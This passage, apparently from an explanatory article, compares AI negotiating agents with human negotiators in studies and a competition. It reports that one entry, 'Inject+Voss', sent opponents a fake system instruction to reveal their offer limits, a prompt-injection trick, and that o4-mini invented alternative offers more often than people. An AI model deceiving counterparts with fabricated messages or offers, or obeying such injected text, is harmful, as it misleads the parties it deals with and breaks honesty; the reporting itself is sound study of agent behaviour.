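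People seem to put more effort than models into learning about the other side. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues classified 30% of people's strategies as active listening and sympathetic questioning, compared with less than 5% for every model. The study compared small models with ordinary participants. *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, a short 2026 post by the agents' developers, claims that the agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. If so, some AI agents already negotiate better than people who have studied negotiation, though the developers were assessing their own work.

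Careful preparation can make up for some of these weaknesses. NegoMate, the agent that won the competition overall, had instructions to consider its goals, the importance of each issue, the worst terms it would accept and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It also kept this reasoning hidden. People have long received the same advice, but few would follow all of it before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

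Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", got the same kind of information by deception. It sent its opponent a fake instruction, supposedly from the system running the negotiation, to give three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, with a promise that the other side would not see them. Opponents that complied revealed their limits. This trick, known as prompt injection, worked well for claiming value, but the agent ranked near the bottom for the impression it left. The trick may also work less well against models with better defences.

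Agents can lie about their own position too. In the house negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. An invented offer can be as useful as a real one if the other side believes it, so skill at lying can partly make up for a weak position. But if the other side calls the bluff, the agent has nothing to fall back on.
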